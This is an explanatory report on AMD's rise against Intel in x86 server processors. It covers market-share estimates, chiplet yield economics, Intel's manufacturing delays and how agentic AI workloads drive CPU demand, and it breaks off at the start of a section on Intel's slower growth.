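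AMD therefore had less than half of the units on either count. Its revenue share is harder to establish, because press accounts of Mercury's reports for these two quarters give unit shares but not revenue shares. In slides for a July event, AMD (2026) put its server CPU revenue share at 46%. This was presumably the first-quarter figure, since Mercury's second-quarter results reached the press only in August (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead*). AMD is aiming for more than 50% of the server CPU market, which its chief executive, Lisa Su, was still describing as an opportunity in May.

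In the second quarter of 2025, AMD had 41% of server revenue and Intel had 59%, so AMD earned about $69 for every $100 that Intel earned. Over the next year, AMD's server revenue grew 73%, according to Sharma's figures, and DCAI's revenue grew 59%. If Intel's server processor revenue grew as fast as the rest of DCAI, AMD earned about $76 for every $100 that Intel earned in the second quarter of 2026, a share of 43%.

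The same method gives a similar result for the third quarter. AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled from a year earlier, according to Kovar, while DCAI's revenue grew 78%. AMD's share was 39.5% in the third quarter of 2025, and an exact doubling of its server revenue would raise that to about 42%. To reach half, its server revenue would have had to grow by about 170%, which "more than doubled" could cover but would considerably understate.

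The assumption about Intel is the weak point in these estimates. DCAI's other products may have grown faster than Xeon, in which case AMD's share was higher than estimated. But the error would have to be very large for AMD to have reached 50% in the second quarter. In that case, Intel's server processor revenue could have grown no more than about 20%, and other products would have had to supply at least two thirds of DCAI's $2.3 billion increase.

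A simpler method is to assume that each AMD processor still brought in 1.7 times as much as an Intel one. With the new unit shares, that gives AMD about 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 49% in the third. But the price gap had probably narrowed by then. TechRadar reports that total server shipments rose 20% in the year to the second quarter. Intel's share fell, so its shipments rose only about 8%. DCAI's revenue rose 59% over the same period, so Intel must have been earning much more per processor. AMD's shipments rose about 52% and its server revenue 73%, so its revenue per processor rose much less. On these figures, AMD's revenue per processor fell from about 1.9 times Intel's to about 1.4 times in a year.

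The estimates from growth rates are therefore more reliable, and they put AMD's share of x86 server revenue well below half. Even under the more favorable assumption about prices, its share had not passed 50% by the third quarter of 2026.

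## How did AMD catch up with Intel in servers?

AMD caught up by selling server processors with far more cores than Intel's during years when Intel could not get its next manufacturing process to work. The company had taken a quarter of the x86 server market once before, in 2006, and then lost almost all of it within ten years. Its second rise, which began with EPYC in 2017, was much slower, and AMD did not pass its 2006 record share until early 2025.

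### Opteron took a quarter of the market

In the early 2000s, Intel's Xeons were 32-bit processors, on which a program could directly address only 4 gigabytes of memory, which was becoming too little for large databases and scientific work. Intel wanted customers who needed more to buy Itanium, a 64-bit line with a different instruction set, so they would have to port their software. AMD instead extended x86, the instruction set Xeons used, to 64 bits. Its Opteron, released in April 2003, ran both existing 32-bit programs and new 64-bit ones.

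Opteron also reached memory faster. The Xeons in a server fetched data over a shared bus, so they competed for the same connection. AMD put the memory controller, the circuit that reads and writes memory, on the processor and linked the processors directly to one another, so each added Opteron brought its own path to memory. The Next Platform's *AMD Finally Breaks The 10 Percent Server Share Barrier* lists these features among the chip's main innovations and reports that some server makers still hesitated to sell it because they feared angering Intel.

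According to Fortt's *Has Intel crushed AMD?* (2007), only IBM had signed up to use Opteron when it launched, but every other major server maker except Dell followed. AMD's share of x86 server processors then jumped from 7.4% to 11.2% in the second quarter of 2005, according to Mercury Research figures reported by Network Computing (2005). A year later it was 25.9%, according to *AMD's Opteron Gains Ground Against Intel* (Network Computing, 2006). The Next Platform, using Mercury's later data, puts that peak at 26.2%.

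### How AMD lost it again

Intel recovered quickly. In May 2006 it launched a dual-core Xeon with a new and much better core design. In November it launched a quad-core Xeon, made by putting two dual-core dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in a single package. AMD wanted all four cores on one die so that they would work together more efficiently, and accepted that its chip, code-named Barcelona, would come later.

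AMD's Barcelona processor was due in the summer of 2007, but testers found a flaw in its translation lookaside buffer, a small table the processor uses to convert a program's addresses into physical memory locations. The flaw could hang the whole system. AMD's workaround reduced the chip's performance by between 5% and 20%, according to TechSpot, and customers could not get a corrected version in volume until the spring of 2008. By then Intel had moved its Xeons to a 45-nanometer process, about a year before AMD expected to do the same.

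AnandTech, again citing Mercury's data, reported that Intel's share of server processors had recovered to about 87% by 2008. AMD had cut prices to defend its remaining share, and the average price of its server chips fell from nearly $400 in the second quarter of 2007 to less than $300 at the end of the year. AMD could hardly afford the cuts, as Fortt reported that it had a quarterly loss of $396 million and more than $5 billion of debt, much of it from buying the graphics company ATI.

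Fortt put much of the blame on overconfidence at AMD, whose executives had promised that Barcelona would beat Intel easily. But Intel's share was already rising in 2006, before Barcelona was due, so Barcelona's flaw can only have worsened a decline that better Xeons had started. In 2009, Intel launched Xeons code-named Nehalem, which The Next Platform describes as similar to Opteron. AMD then had neither the better design nor the better manufacturing process.

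AMD's share of the server market fell to 4.4% in 2012, according to Trefis' *Here's How AMD Can Recapture Its Lost Server Market Share* (2013). A new core design, Bulldozer, won some supercomputer customers, but by 2015, according to eWeek, the Opterons that used it competed only with Intel's low-end Xeon E3. AMD also spent money on side projects. It planned server chips with Arm cores, and in 2012 it bought a server maker, SeaMicro, whose products it discontinued three years later. The research firm IDC put AMD's market share at 0.4% in 2016.

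### EPYC started from almost nothing

Intel controlled more than 99% of the server chip market when AMD introduced EPYC in June 2017, according to *AMD Wants To Pound Intel With New Data Center Chips* (Pressman, 2017). Intel had used that position to make customers pay more for certain features. It left some memory and storage features out of cheaper Xeons, and buyers who wanted the fastest connections had to buy a two-processor server even if one processor would have been enough. AMD included these features in every EPYC.

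In AMD's tests, an EPYC 7251, which cost about $400, beat a comparable Xeon by 23%. That result deserves some caution because AMD chose the tests and Intel was about to replace the Xeons it used. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Dell, Lenovo, Microsoft and Baidu promised to use the new chips, a much better start than Opteron had with IBM alone. Yet at the end of 2018, a year and a half later, AMD had only 3.2% of the market.

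The unit shares in the table are Mercury's figures for the last quarter of each year, as published in Tom's Hardware's *AMD gained consumer desktop and laptop CPU market share in 2024*.

| Year | AMD's unit share | Change in points | Notable server launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.8% | | First EPYC; Intel's Skylake Xeons |
| 2018 | 3.2% | +2.4 | |
| 2019 | 4.5% | +1.3 | Second EPYC (7 nm); Intel's Cascade Lake (14 nm) |
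| 2020 | 7.1% | +2.6 | Cascade Lake refresh (14 nm) |
| 2021 | 10.7% | +3.6 | Third EPYC; Intel's Ice Lake (10 nm) |
| 2022 | 17.6% | +6.9 | Fourth EPYC |
| 2023 | 23.1% | +5.5 | Intel's Sapphire Rapids |
| 2024 | 25.1% | +2.0 | Fifth EPYC; Xeon 6 |

Other published figures for AMD's share in these years can be higher. For the first quarter of 2021, The Next Platform gives AMD 11.5%, whereas Mercury's broad count gives 8.9%. CRN's *AMD's Q1 Server Gain Against Intel Was Largest Since 2006* reports that AMD preferred to measure its shipments against a smaller market that excluded processors for network and storage equipment. Mercury's Dean McCarron told CRN that even after that quarter's gain, AMD's server shipments were far below their record of 15 years before.

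### Chiplets and the cost of large processors

A server processor with many cores needs a lot of silicon, and large dies are expensive because a single defect can ruin one. AMD built EPYC from several smaller dies, called chiplets, in these steps:

1. Designers divide the processor into parts that can work on separate dies, and add circuits through which the dies exchange data.
2. The foundry prints many copies of each small die on a wafer.
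3. Technicians test the dies and throw away the faulty ones.
4. A packaging plant mounts the good dies side by side on a substrate, a small board whose wiring connects them.
5. The finished package fits into one socket, and the server uses it as one processor.

A simple formula gives the saving. If defects fall on the wafer at random, a die of area A has A × D defects on average, where D is the number of defects per square centimeter. The proportion of dies with no defect at all, called the yield, is then

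yield = exp(−A × D)

Suppose there are 0.1 defects per square centimeter. A die of 700 mm², or 7 cm², has 0.7 defects on average, so the yield is exp(−0.7), or about 50%. A die of 70 mm² has a yield of exp(−0.07), or about 93%.

The manufacturer must therefore make about 1,410 mm² of silicon (700 ÷ 0.497) to get one good processor on a single 700 mm² die. Ten good 70 mm² dies take about 750 mm² (700 ÷ 0.932), or 47% less. The wafer has as many defects either way, but each defect wastes a tenth as much silicon when the dies are smaller.

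All of this saving depends on the test in step 3. If the packaging plant took ten dies without testing them, the chance that all ten were good would be 0.932 to the tenth power, or about 50%, the same as for the single large die. *Enabling the Transition to Heterogeneous Integration*, a set of AMD slides (Black, 2021), lists this testing among the method's main difficulties, because engineers have to check a die before it has its normal power supply and connections.

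*Pioneering Chiplet Technology and Design* (White, Naffziger and colleagues, 2021), a paper by AMD's designers, estimates that a 32-core version of the first EPYC on a single die would have needed 777 mm². AMD instead used four dies of 213 mm² each. Their total area was 852 mm², about 10% more, because each die needed circuits to communicate with the others. In a passage quoted by The Next Platform, the designers still put the cost at 0.59 of the single-die version. The simple formula gives a similar ratio of 0.62. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, and counting the silicon lost to defective dies, the four-die version needs 1,054 mm² and the single-die version 1,690 mm².

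The agreement is only a rough check, since real costs include several things that the formula omits:

- Packaging costs more with several dies, and some packages fail during assembly. AMD (2024) concedes that a system's overall yield can be lower for this reason even when each chiplet's yield is higher.
- Later EPYC processors also need an input/output die, which handles memory and outside connections.
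- Manufacturers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die as a cheaper model. This rescues many large dies and so makes the advantage of small ones smaller.
- Defects tend to cluster. Two AMD engineers, Loh and Swaminathan, in *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, use the textbook formula 1/(1 + D × A)^N. With N set to 1, the 700 mm² die has a yield of 59%, and the ten small dies save 37% of the silicon instead of 47%.

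Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, observed that engineers often mentioned the cost advantage of such designs but rarely calculated it.

Using several dies also reduces performance somewhat. Moving data between dies is slower and uses more power than moving it within one. In the first EPYC, each die had its own share of the memory, so a core often had to fetch data through a neighboring die. Intel's 2017 warning that AMD's designs might perform inconsistently therefore had a technical basis.

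AMD's second-generation EPYC, launched in 2019, solved much of that problem. It had up to 64 cores, twice as many as its predecessor, on up to eight small dies of eight cores each. A larger die in the middle connected them all to memory. AMD used TSMC's new 7-nanometer process only for the core dies. Input/output circuits hardly shrink with a newer process, so AMD had the central die made in an older, cheaper one. AMD could make cheaper models by mounting fewer core dies, and it used the same kind of core die in its Ryzen desktop processors.

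### Intel's lost years

Intel still had no server processor made on a comparable process in 2019. It had planned to start volume production on its 10-nanometer process in the second half of 2018, but in April 2018 it moved the date to 2019 (Intel, 2018). The numbers in process names are only labels, and according to Electronic Design, Intel regarded its 10-nanometer process as equal to TSMC's 7-nanometer process, which had entered volume production in 2018.

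Defects were the immediate cause of the delay. Fabs print circuits with light, and when lines are too fine for one exposure they use several, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure can introduce defects. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* reported that Intel's version produced too many defects for the chips to be economical. Multipatterning can't be the whole explanation, though, because TSMC's first 7-nanometer process also relied on it.

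Such defects reduce the yield of large server dies most. Intel's first 10-nanometer server processor, Ice Lake, had 660 mm² of silicon, according to *Intel 3rd Gen Xeon Scalable (Ice Lake SP) Review* (Frumusanu, 2021). If a new process had 0.5 defects per square centimeter, five times as many as in the earlier example, the same formula would give a yield of about 4% for a 660 mm² die and about 70% for a 70 mm² die. Besides saving AMD money, chiplets therefore allowed it to use a new process for server processors early, while defects were still common.

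Intel filled the gap with improved versions of its 14-nanometer Xeons. The Next Platform describes the Cascade Lake processors of 2019 and 2020 as little more than the 2017 models with slightly higher speeds, a few more cores and somewhat lower prices. The standard ones had at most 28 cores. Intel also offered a 56-core version with two dies in one package, but it drew 400 watts.

Ice Lake finally launched in April 2021 with up to 40 cores. AMD's third-generation EPYC, released a few weeks earlier, had up to 64, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel Ice Lake Xeon Platinum 8380 Review* pointed out. Estimates of Ice Lake's delay depend on which Intel plan they are measured against. Intel's mid-2020 roadmap still showed it arriving that year, but ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake Edition Marks the Start and End* (2021) puts the delay at three years or more.

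Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, was late too. In June 2021, Lisa Spelman, who ran Intel's Xeon business, announced that production would begin in the first quarter of 2022 because Intel wanted more time to validate the chip. Intel then postponed the increase in production volume again, according to TweakTown's *Intel Xeon Sapphire Rapids delayed*, and did not officially launch the chip until January 2023. AMD gained 6.9 points of market share in 2022, more than in any other year since EPYC's launch.

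AMD avoided similar trouble partly because it no longer owned factories. It had spun them off years earlier as GlobalFoundries, which abandoned its 7-nanometer process in August 2018. The Next Platform argues that AMD would have had to pay for that failure if it had kept the factories. As a customer, AMD could take its designs to TSMC instead.

For a long time, none of this showed in Intel's results. In the first quarter of 2018, just before Intel announced the 10-nanometer delay, its Data Center Group grew revenue by 24% to $5.2 billion and kept half of it as operating profit. The market was growing, and few customers had left. But competition eventually forced Intel to sell its server chips at large discounts, according to Shilov's *For the first time ever, AMD outsells Intel in the datacenter space*. By the third quarter of 2024, Intel's Data Center and AI group (DCAI) kept only about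 a tenth of its revenue as operating profit, even excluding losses at Intel's factories. At the end of that year, AMD had 35.5% of server processor revenue.

It is hard to tell how much of AMD's gain came from its own designs and how much from Intel's failures. The first EPYC already used chiplets but had no manufacturing advantage, and AMD reached only about 3% of the market with it, which might suggest that Intel's delays mattered more. But buyers had little time to react before the next generation arrived, and TSMC's process alone would not have given AMD 64 cores at a competitive price.

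### Turin and Xeon 6

By early 2026, AMD and Intel were closer in technology than they had been in 2019. AMD's latest server processors were the fifth-generation EPYC, code-named Turin, and Intel's were the Xeon 6. Both lines came out in 2024, and Intel, like AMD, now builds its large server processors from several dies. The table compares leading models at their launch prices.

| | EPYC 9755 | EPYC 9965 | Xeon 6980P |
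|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 128 | 192, more compact | 128 |
| Process for the cores | TSMC 4 nm | TSMC 3 nm | Intel 3 |
| List price at launch | $12,984 | $14,813 | $17,800 |
| Price per core | $101 | $77 | $139 |

Intel has since lowered its price, by as much as $5,000 on 128-core models, according to a TechPowerUp forum comment that cites Tom's Hardware. That would make the top Xeon about as expensive as AMD's 128-core model. Hyperscalers negotiate their own prices, so list prices are a poor guide to what they pay. Intel also sells Xeon 6 models with smaller cores, up to 144 in the widely available version, for work that divides easily into many light tasks.

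According to a reader's summary under Shilov's article, ServeTheHome's tests showed that the 128-core EPYC was faster overall than the 128-core Xeon, and that the 192-core model was faster still. This secondhand summary is weak evidence for the size of AMD's advantage, but it is consistent with Intel's pricing. Intel would have had little reason to cut its chip's price by more than a quarter so soon if the chip had been faster than AMD's.

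The Xeon is better for some kinds of work. Since Sapphire Rapids, Xeon cores have included circuits called Advanced Matrix Extensions, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, the main operation in AI models. Spelman reported that early Sapphire Rapids chips trained and ran such models more than twice as fast as the previous Xeon. That comparison didn't include AMD's chips, but Turin has no equivalent circuits, so a company that runs small AI models on CPUs alone may do better with a Xeon. The top Xeon 6 models also accept a faster type of memory module, with roughly 40% more bandwidth than Turin's, which helps in tasks such as simulating weather or airflow, where the cores spend much of their time waiting for data.

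For most other server work, core count and power use matter more. In August 2025, DIGITIMES attributed AMD's continued success in winning business customers to its advantages in both.

### Why buyers switch slowly

In the second half of 2019, AMD offered more than twice as many cores as Intel's standard Xeons, but a year later it had only 6.6% of the market. Its share took four years to grow from 7% at the end of 2020 to 25%. AMD's earlier Opteron chips had gained about as much share in five quarters.

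Before a large company buys thousands of servers, it tests the new model with its own programs, checks the firmware and watches for failures, which can take many months. Intel said it was validating Sapphire Rapids for longer partly to make deployment easier for customers. Alexey Stolyar, chief technology officer of the server builder International Computer Concepts, told CRN in 2021 that having two strong suppliers would mean more testing for buyers. Many firms had long been able to skip comparing suppliers because Intel was, in practice, the only one.

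Software is a smaller obstacle, since programs for a Xeon generally run on an EPYC. In 2021, ServeTheHome advised readers to stay with Xeon if they depended on AVX-512, a set of instructions for calculating with many numbers at once, or on Optane, Intel's special memory. AMD has since added AVX-512 to its fourth-generation EPYC, and Intel has discontinued Optane. But companies often move a running virtual machine from one server to another, for example to repair the first, and this still generally doesn't work between Intel and AMD processors. A firm that adds EPYC servers to its Xeon servers therefore has to manage them as a separate group.

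ServeTheHome noted that some organizations had a rule that they bought Intel. Others wanted AMD as a second supplier so that Intel could not charge them as much as it had between 2015 and 2019. Contracts can now fix such choices for years. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel had signed ten long-term agreements to supply CPUs by the summer of 2026, including one with Google. Customers who have committed to Xeons will keep buying them for a while, even if AMD's next processors are better.

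Yet buyers do not always move slowly, as AMD's server share fell by about half between the middle of 2006 and 2008. Customers could easily go back to Intel then because nearly every server maker already sold Xeon machines that they had tested and trusted. EPYC had no such base in 2017, but both product lines have one now, so a clear lead by either company could shift the market faster than it did after 2019.

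## Why did AMD's server CPU revenue grow by more than half?

AMD's server CPU revenue grew by more than 50% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, mainly because AMD shipped about a third more processors. AMD and Intel together shipped only about a tenth more, and AMD supplied nearly all of the increase. AMD credits AI, especially agentic AI, for much of the demand. Agents need CPUs for work that ordinary chatbots don't do, but how many processors that work requires is very uncertain.

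### What AMD told investors

On its May 2026 earnings call, AMD reported that sales of server CPUs to cloud companies and to other businesses had each grown by more than 50%. It named AI as the main reason for the cloud growth and said every major cloud provider had bought more EPYC processors for ordinary computing and data processing, hosting accelerators, and running agents. The number of EPYC instance types on offer had risen by nearly 50%, to more than 1,600, but this figure counts catalog entries rather than machines.

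AMD explained its business sales differently, citing new customers in finance, health care and industry, and growing sales to small and medium-sized firms, where it had recently added sales staff. Sales to other businesses did not lag far behind sales to hyperscalers, which suggests that hyperscalers' AI projects were not the only source of growth.

### Volume, share and price

A company's revenue from a product depends on how many units the whole market ships, what share of them the company supplies and what it earns on each. Its growth is therefore the product of three factors:

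revenue growth = market volume × unit share × average selling price

Total server CPU shipments were more than 10% higher than a year earlier, according to Mercury Research figures in TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*. AMD's share of them rose from 27.2% to 33.2%, so AMD shipped about 34% more server CPUs (1.10 × 33.2 ÷ 27.2 = 1.34). For its revenue to grow by 50%, its average price must have risen by about 12% (1.50 ÷ 1.34 = 1.12).

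| Factor | Change over the year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Market volume | × 1.10 | Mercury's estimate |
| AMD's unit share | × 1.22 | Mercury's estimate |
| AMD's average selling price | × 1.12 | Inferred from the other three |
| AMD's server CPU revenue | × 1.50 | AMD's accounts, as a minimum |

Only the revenue growth figure comes from a company's accounts, and AMD gave it as "more than 50%". The price factor is calculated from the other numbers, so any errors in them affect it. If AMD's server revenue had grown 60%, as Mercury's revenue shares suggest, the price factor would be 1.19. Lisa Su told a UBS analyst that prices and units had both risen but that the growth was "much more unit-driven". With units up 34%, that description fits a 12% price rise somewhat better than a 19% rise, so revenue growth was probably closer to 50% than 60%.

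For every 100 server processors AMD and Intel shipped in early 2025, about 27 came from AMD and 73 from Intel. A year later they shipped 110, with 36 to 37 from AMD and 73 to 74 from Intel, so AMD supplied more than nine of the ten additional processors. If AMD's share had stayed the same, its server CPU revenue would have grown by about 23%, close to the 22% growth in Intel's data center segment.

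The same calculation works for the next two quarters. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (2026) puts server CPU shipments at 8.13 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7.83 million in the second quarter and 6.59 million a year earlier. AMD's revenue grew 73% in the second quarter, based on Sharma's figures, and at least 100% in the third, when server sales to both groups of customers more than doubled.

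| Compared with a year earlier | Market volume | AMD's unit share | Average price (inferred) | AMD's server revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | × 1.10 | × 1.22 | × 1.12 | × 1.50 |
| Q2 2026 | × 1.20 | × 1.26 | × 1.14 | × 1.73 |
| Q3 2026 | × 1.23 | × 1.28 | × 1.27 | × 2.00 |

The third-quarter row is the least reliable, because it combines Jon Peddie Research's volumes with Mercury's shares. Jon Peddie Research's own estimate of AMD's share that quarter is slightly lower, at 34.1%. Still, it is fairly clear that AMD's gain in share was already large in the first quarter and grew only a little afterward, while growth in the whole market more than doubled. A general surge in demand therefore explains the later quarters better than the first.

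However, shipments can understate demand when chips are scarce. In May, Su described supply as tight, so customers may have wanted many more processors in the first quarter than the two companies could deliver.

### Why an agent needs CPUs

A chatbot answers a question by running its model once, almost entirely on accelerators. An agent runs its model many times and acts in between. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a program that reads medical images:

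1. A control program called a harness, which runs on a CPU, adds instructions to the request and sends it to the model.
2. The accelerators' host CPU converts the text into tokens, the numbered pieces of words that a model works with. The accelerators run the model, which produces a command to search the program's code.
3. The harness carries out the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's mistakes can't damage anything else. A CPU does the searching.
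4. The harness adds the search results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The sandbox waits while the accelerators work.
5. After several such rounds the model writes a correction. CPUs edit the file, compile the program and run its tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model and the loop continues.
6. When the tests pass, the model writes a short report for the programmer.

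Other agents query databases, fetch web pages or clean up data, and nearly all of these tools run on CPUs too. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of coding tasks, with a median length of about eight minutes. Running tests took 73% of command-line time with one model and 45% with the other. In most runs, the agent repeated the same test command at least three times in a row. When the researchers gave an agent one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions, so the same task can need quite different amounts of computing.

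Accelerators also depend on a host CPU to send them work, and they sit idle if it falls behind. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) examines this problem on Nvidia GPUs with Intel host CPUs and cautions that AMD hosts with many cores may behave differently.

Training agents also takes CPUs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, tests grade the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Each attempt needs a sandbox to work in, and usually a second one for grading. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the service Amazon built to provide these sandboxes. In two weeks it created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, which used up to 432 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs at once. The service received an average of 1.8 requests for new sandboxes per second, but as many as 132 in one second when two runs started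 together.

### How much of an agent's time goes to tools?

Researchers have timed both halves of this loop since late 2025 and found that tools take between 2% and 89% of a task's running time.

The highest figures come from Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), who describe their perspective as CPU-centric in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*. They ran five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a much faster GPU than the other. In an agent that answered questions from a 115-gigabyte collection of documents, searching took 81% to 89% of the time. The search was exact, meaning it compared the question with every entry. Many real systems use approximate searches, which need far less computing. In Toolformer, by contrast, an agent that sent math problems to an outside calculator, the model took 77% to 88% of the time.

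The coding agent spent 25% to 38% of its time running commands when the model ran on the slower GPU, and up to 65% when it ran on the faster one. A faster accelerator shortens the model's part of the job but not the CPU's. If accelerators keep improving faster than CPUs, tools will take up a growing share of the time.

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with open models on five sets of tasks, and tools took between 2% and 29% of the time. Intel employees, including Souvik Kundu, worked on both this study and the earlier one, and Intel profits if buyers think they need more CPUs. Since both studies have this tie to Intel, it can't by itself explain why the earlier figures were so high, and the choice of tasks matters more.

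*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of time spent on local tools varied by task within a single setup. It was 62% in document retrieval, 39% in coding and 10.5% in web search, where the agent mostly waited for distant websites and for the model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 13% to 48% with three open-source harnesses, and *AgentLens* (2026) reports about 22% to 43% across several more.

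| Study | Authors at AMD or Intel? | Kinds of task | Tools' share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Intel | Retrieval, math, web, coding, chemistry | About 12% to 89% |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Coding | 20% to 35%, not counting start-up |
| Yuan and colleagues | Intel | Coding, data analysis, general assistance | 2% to 29% |
| Park and colleagues | AMD | Coding, command line, research | 13% to 48% |
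| Choi and colleagues | No | Retrieval, web search, coding | 10.5% to 62% |

The typical figure for coding, the most common use in these studies, is between a fifth and two fifths. These averages depend heavily on a few slow commands. *TraceLab* (2026) describes traces of real coding sessions with Claude in which 70% of tool calls finished within a second and made up less than 1% of all tool time, while the 5% that lasted more than a minute made up 92%.

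### From running time to purchases

These percentages don't show how many processors a buyer needs, because they measure elapsed time, including time when the CPU is idle. The agents that Zheng and colleagues recorded used an average of 7.6% to 13.2% of one core. A machine with 24 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory could hold 32 to 64 of them, at which point its memory was full but its cores were less than 36% busy. Park and colleagues found that the CPUs in their sandboxes were idle more than 80% of the time. CPU use was similarly uneven in about 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform run by Ant Group, which helped fund their work. At Amazon, agents used 10.5% of the CPU capacity they had requested.

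By a rough calculation, reserving idle CPU capacity instead of sharing it could mean buying fifteen times as many CPUs for the same measured workload. Park and colleagues had one Nvidia H100 GPU serve 32 agents. If each agent needs 13% of a core, together they need about four cores, and a 128-core EPYC could support the agents of 30 such GPUs. But Amazon's service reserved two virtual CPUs for each sandbox and did not share them while they were idle. If each virtual CPU is a whole core, the same 32 agents take up 64 cores, and the EPYC can support the agents of only two GPUs. These numbers come from different agents and models, so they don't show how many CPUs a real data center would need.

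Operators have a practical reason to leave idle sandboxes running, because repeatedly shutting them down can cost more. Park and colleagues calculated the cost of running their agents on one of Amazon's services if each sandbox shut down after every command. The charge for running the sandbox would fall by 65%, but saving and restoring its contents each time would raise the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. They estimate that an ideal system could cut the cost to a third of that of leaving it on. Some of today's demand for CPUs may therefore come from immature software, and could shrink as the software improves.

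On the other hand, buyers have little reason to economize on CPUs when accelerators cost so much more. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in the same training runs. Doubling the CPU capacity would have cost at most another 4% of the GPU bill, but too little can leave GPUs idle. When Raj and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous web tasks from 64 to 128, a step that ran on CPUs took about twice as long on average, while the model's response time hardly changed. The same seems true of electricity, which limits how much equipment many data centers can install. *KAIROS* (2026) describes the GPU side as the dominant consumer of power when serving agents.

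The right mix of CPUs and GPUs is still unsettled. Su suggested in May that CPUs may come to match GPUs in number, but Jon Peddie Research noted in November that the ratio of GPUs to CPUs had risen in cloud inference, the running of finished models. AMD has since introduced Helion, a design for agent systems that lets customers choose the mix, according to its third-quarter release (AMD, 2026).

### Could something other than AI explain the growth?

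Companies often keep servers for five or six years, so many machines from around 2020 were due for replacement in 2025 and 2026. AMD gave no figure for replacement sales. Su estimated that the market for general-purpose server CPUs, which would include most replacements, was growing at a low double-digit rate. That is close to the first quarter's 10% growth in market volume but far below AMD's revenue growth.

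Replacement also tends to reduce the number of processors sold. One 128-core EPYC has more cores than four of the 28-core Xeons that were standard in 2020, so a company that only wanted the same capacity would buy fewer chips at a higher price each. Replacement probably helped AMD's sales to businesses and raised its average price, but it can't easily explain why processor shipments across the market were 23% higher in the third quarter than a year before.

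**Higher prices.** AMD said it was passing some of its higher costs on to customers. Jean Hu also attributed the higher average price to the larger core counts of new generations. The 12% rise in the first quarter includes both effects, which AMD did not separate. Even if the whole rise came from charging more for the same mix of chips, the growth in units alone would have increased revenue by 34%.

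Intel's server shipments were almost flat over the year while its data center revenue grew 22%, which suggests that it also earned roughly a fifth more per processor, through some combination of higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products. By the third quarter, AMD's revenue per processor was at least 27% higher than a year earlier. Jon Peddie Research says that agentic AI was supporting a more valuable mix of products as well as higher volumes. Su had said in May that most of AMD's growth for the rest of the year would come from selling more processors, and this held in the third quarter, when AMD shipped nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

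**Ordering ahead.** Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, and AMD's customers may have done so in 2026. They were already discussing their CPU needs for 2027 and 2028 with AMD, and Su said data center customers cared mostly about securing supply. Mercury's shipment figures would include any stockpiled chips.

Some evidence suggests that buyers were not stockpiling chips. AMD reported record sales by its distributors and server makers to businesses, so those chips were not piling up with intermediaries. It also said that it was working with customers and memory suppliers to make sure each processor had memory to go with it, since memory was scarce and a server can't run without it. Early orders should eventually reduce later ones, but shipments rose in both of the next two quarters. Two quarters are not enough to settle the question, though, because buyers have a reason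 to keep ordering early while chips are scarce, and any excess would become visible only after the shortage ends.

**Sales taken from Intel.** AMD's larger share was the biggest of the three factors in the first quarter. But Intel's server processor shipments also rose, by about 0.5 million in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 1.1 million for AMD, based on Jon Peddie Research's totals and Mercury's shares.

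AMD therefore grew by supplying most of the additional processors, not by shrinking Intel's business. Intel might have won many of those orders if it had had enough chips, though the number is unknown. According to The Daily Upside, Intel's chief executive said that fall that the company could supply only about half of what customers wanted. Growing demand worsened Intel's shortage, and the shortage led more of the new orders to go to AMD.

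### AMD's $120 billion forecast

In November 2025, AMD forecast that the server CPU market would grow about 18% a year, to roughly $60 billion in 2030. In May 2026, it raised the forecast to more than 35% a year and over $120 billion. Working back from 2030 at those growth rates gives a 2025 market of about $26 billion under the first forecast and $27 billion under the second, so AMD raised its estimate of future growth and left its estimate of the current market about the same.

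Nearly all of the change depends on AI. Suppose that every server CPU sold in 2025 had gone to ordinary computing and that this demand grows 12% a year, in line with Su's estimate. Ordinary demand would then reach about $47 billion in 2030. The other $73 billion would have to come from CPUs that host accelerators or run agents, and Su expects agents to be the largest source of growth.

AMD, which sells these CPUs, based its forecast on customers' own long-term plans and on an analysis of the work that CPUs do in AI systems. Customers who fear a shortage have a reason to exaggerate their plans, and the technical studies vary widely in how many CPUs they estimate an agent needs. AMD also stood to benefit if investors and suppliers believed the market would be large, because it was asking its suppliers for much more manufacturing capacity at the time.

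Sales have kept up with the forecast so far. AMD's server revenue was about $3.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an estimated 43% of the x86 market. That implies total x86 server sales of about $9 billion, or $36 billion a year, which matches 35% growth from 2025. Some of the growth came from higher prices, which may not last once supply catches up. AMD has become more confident since May. In November, Su said she expected its server revenue to double in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026).

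## Why did Intel grow more slowly that quarter?

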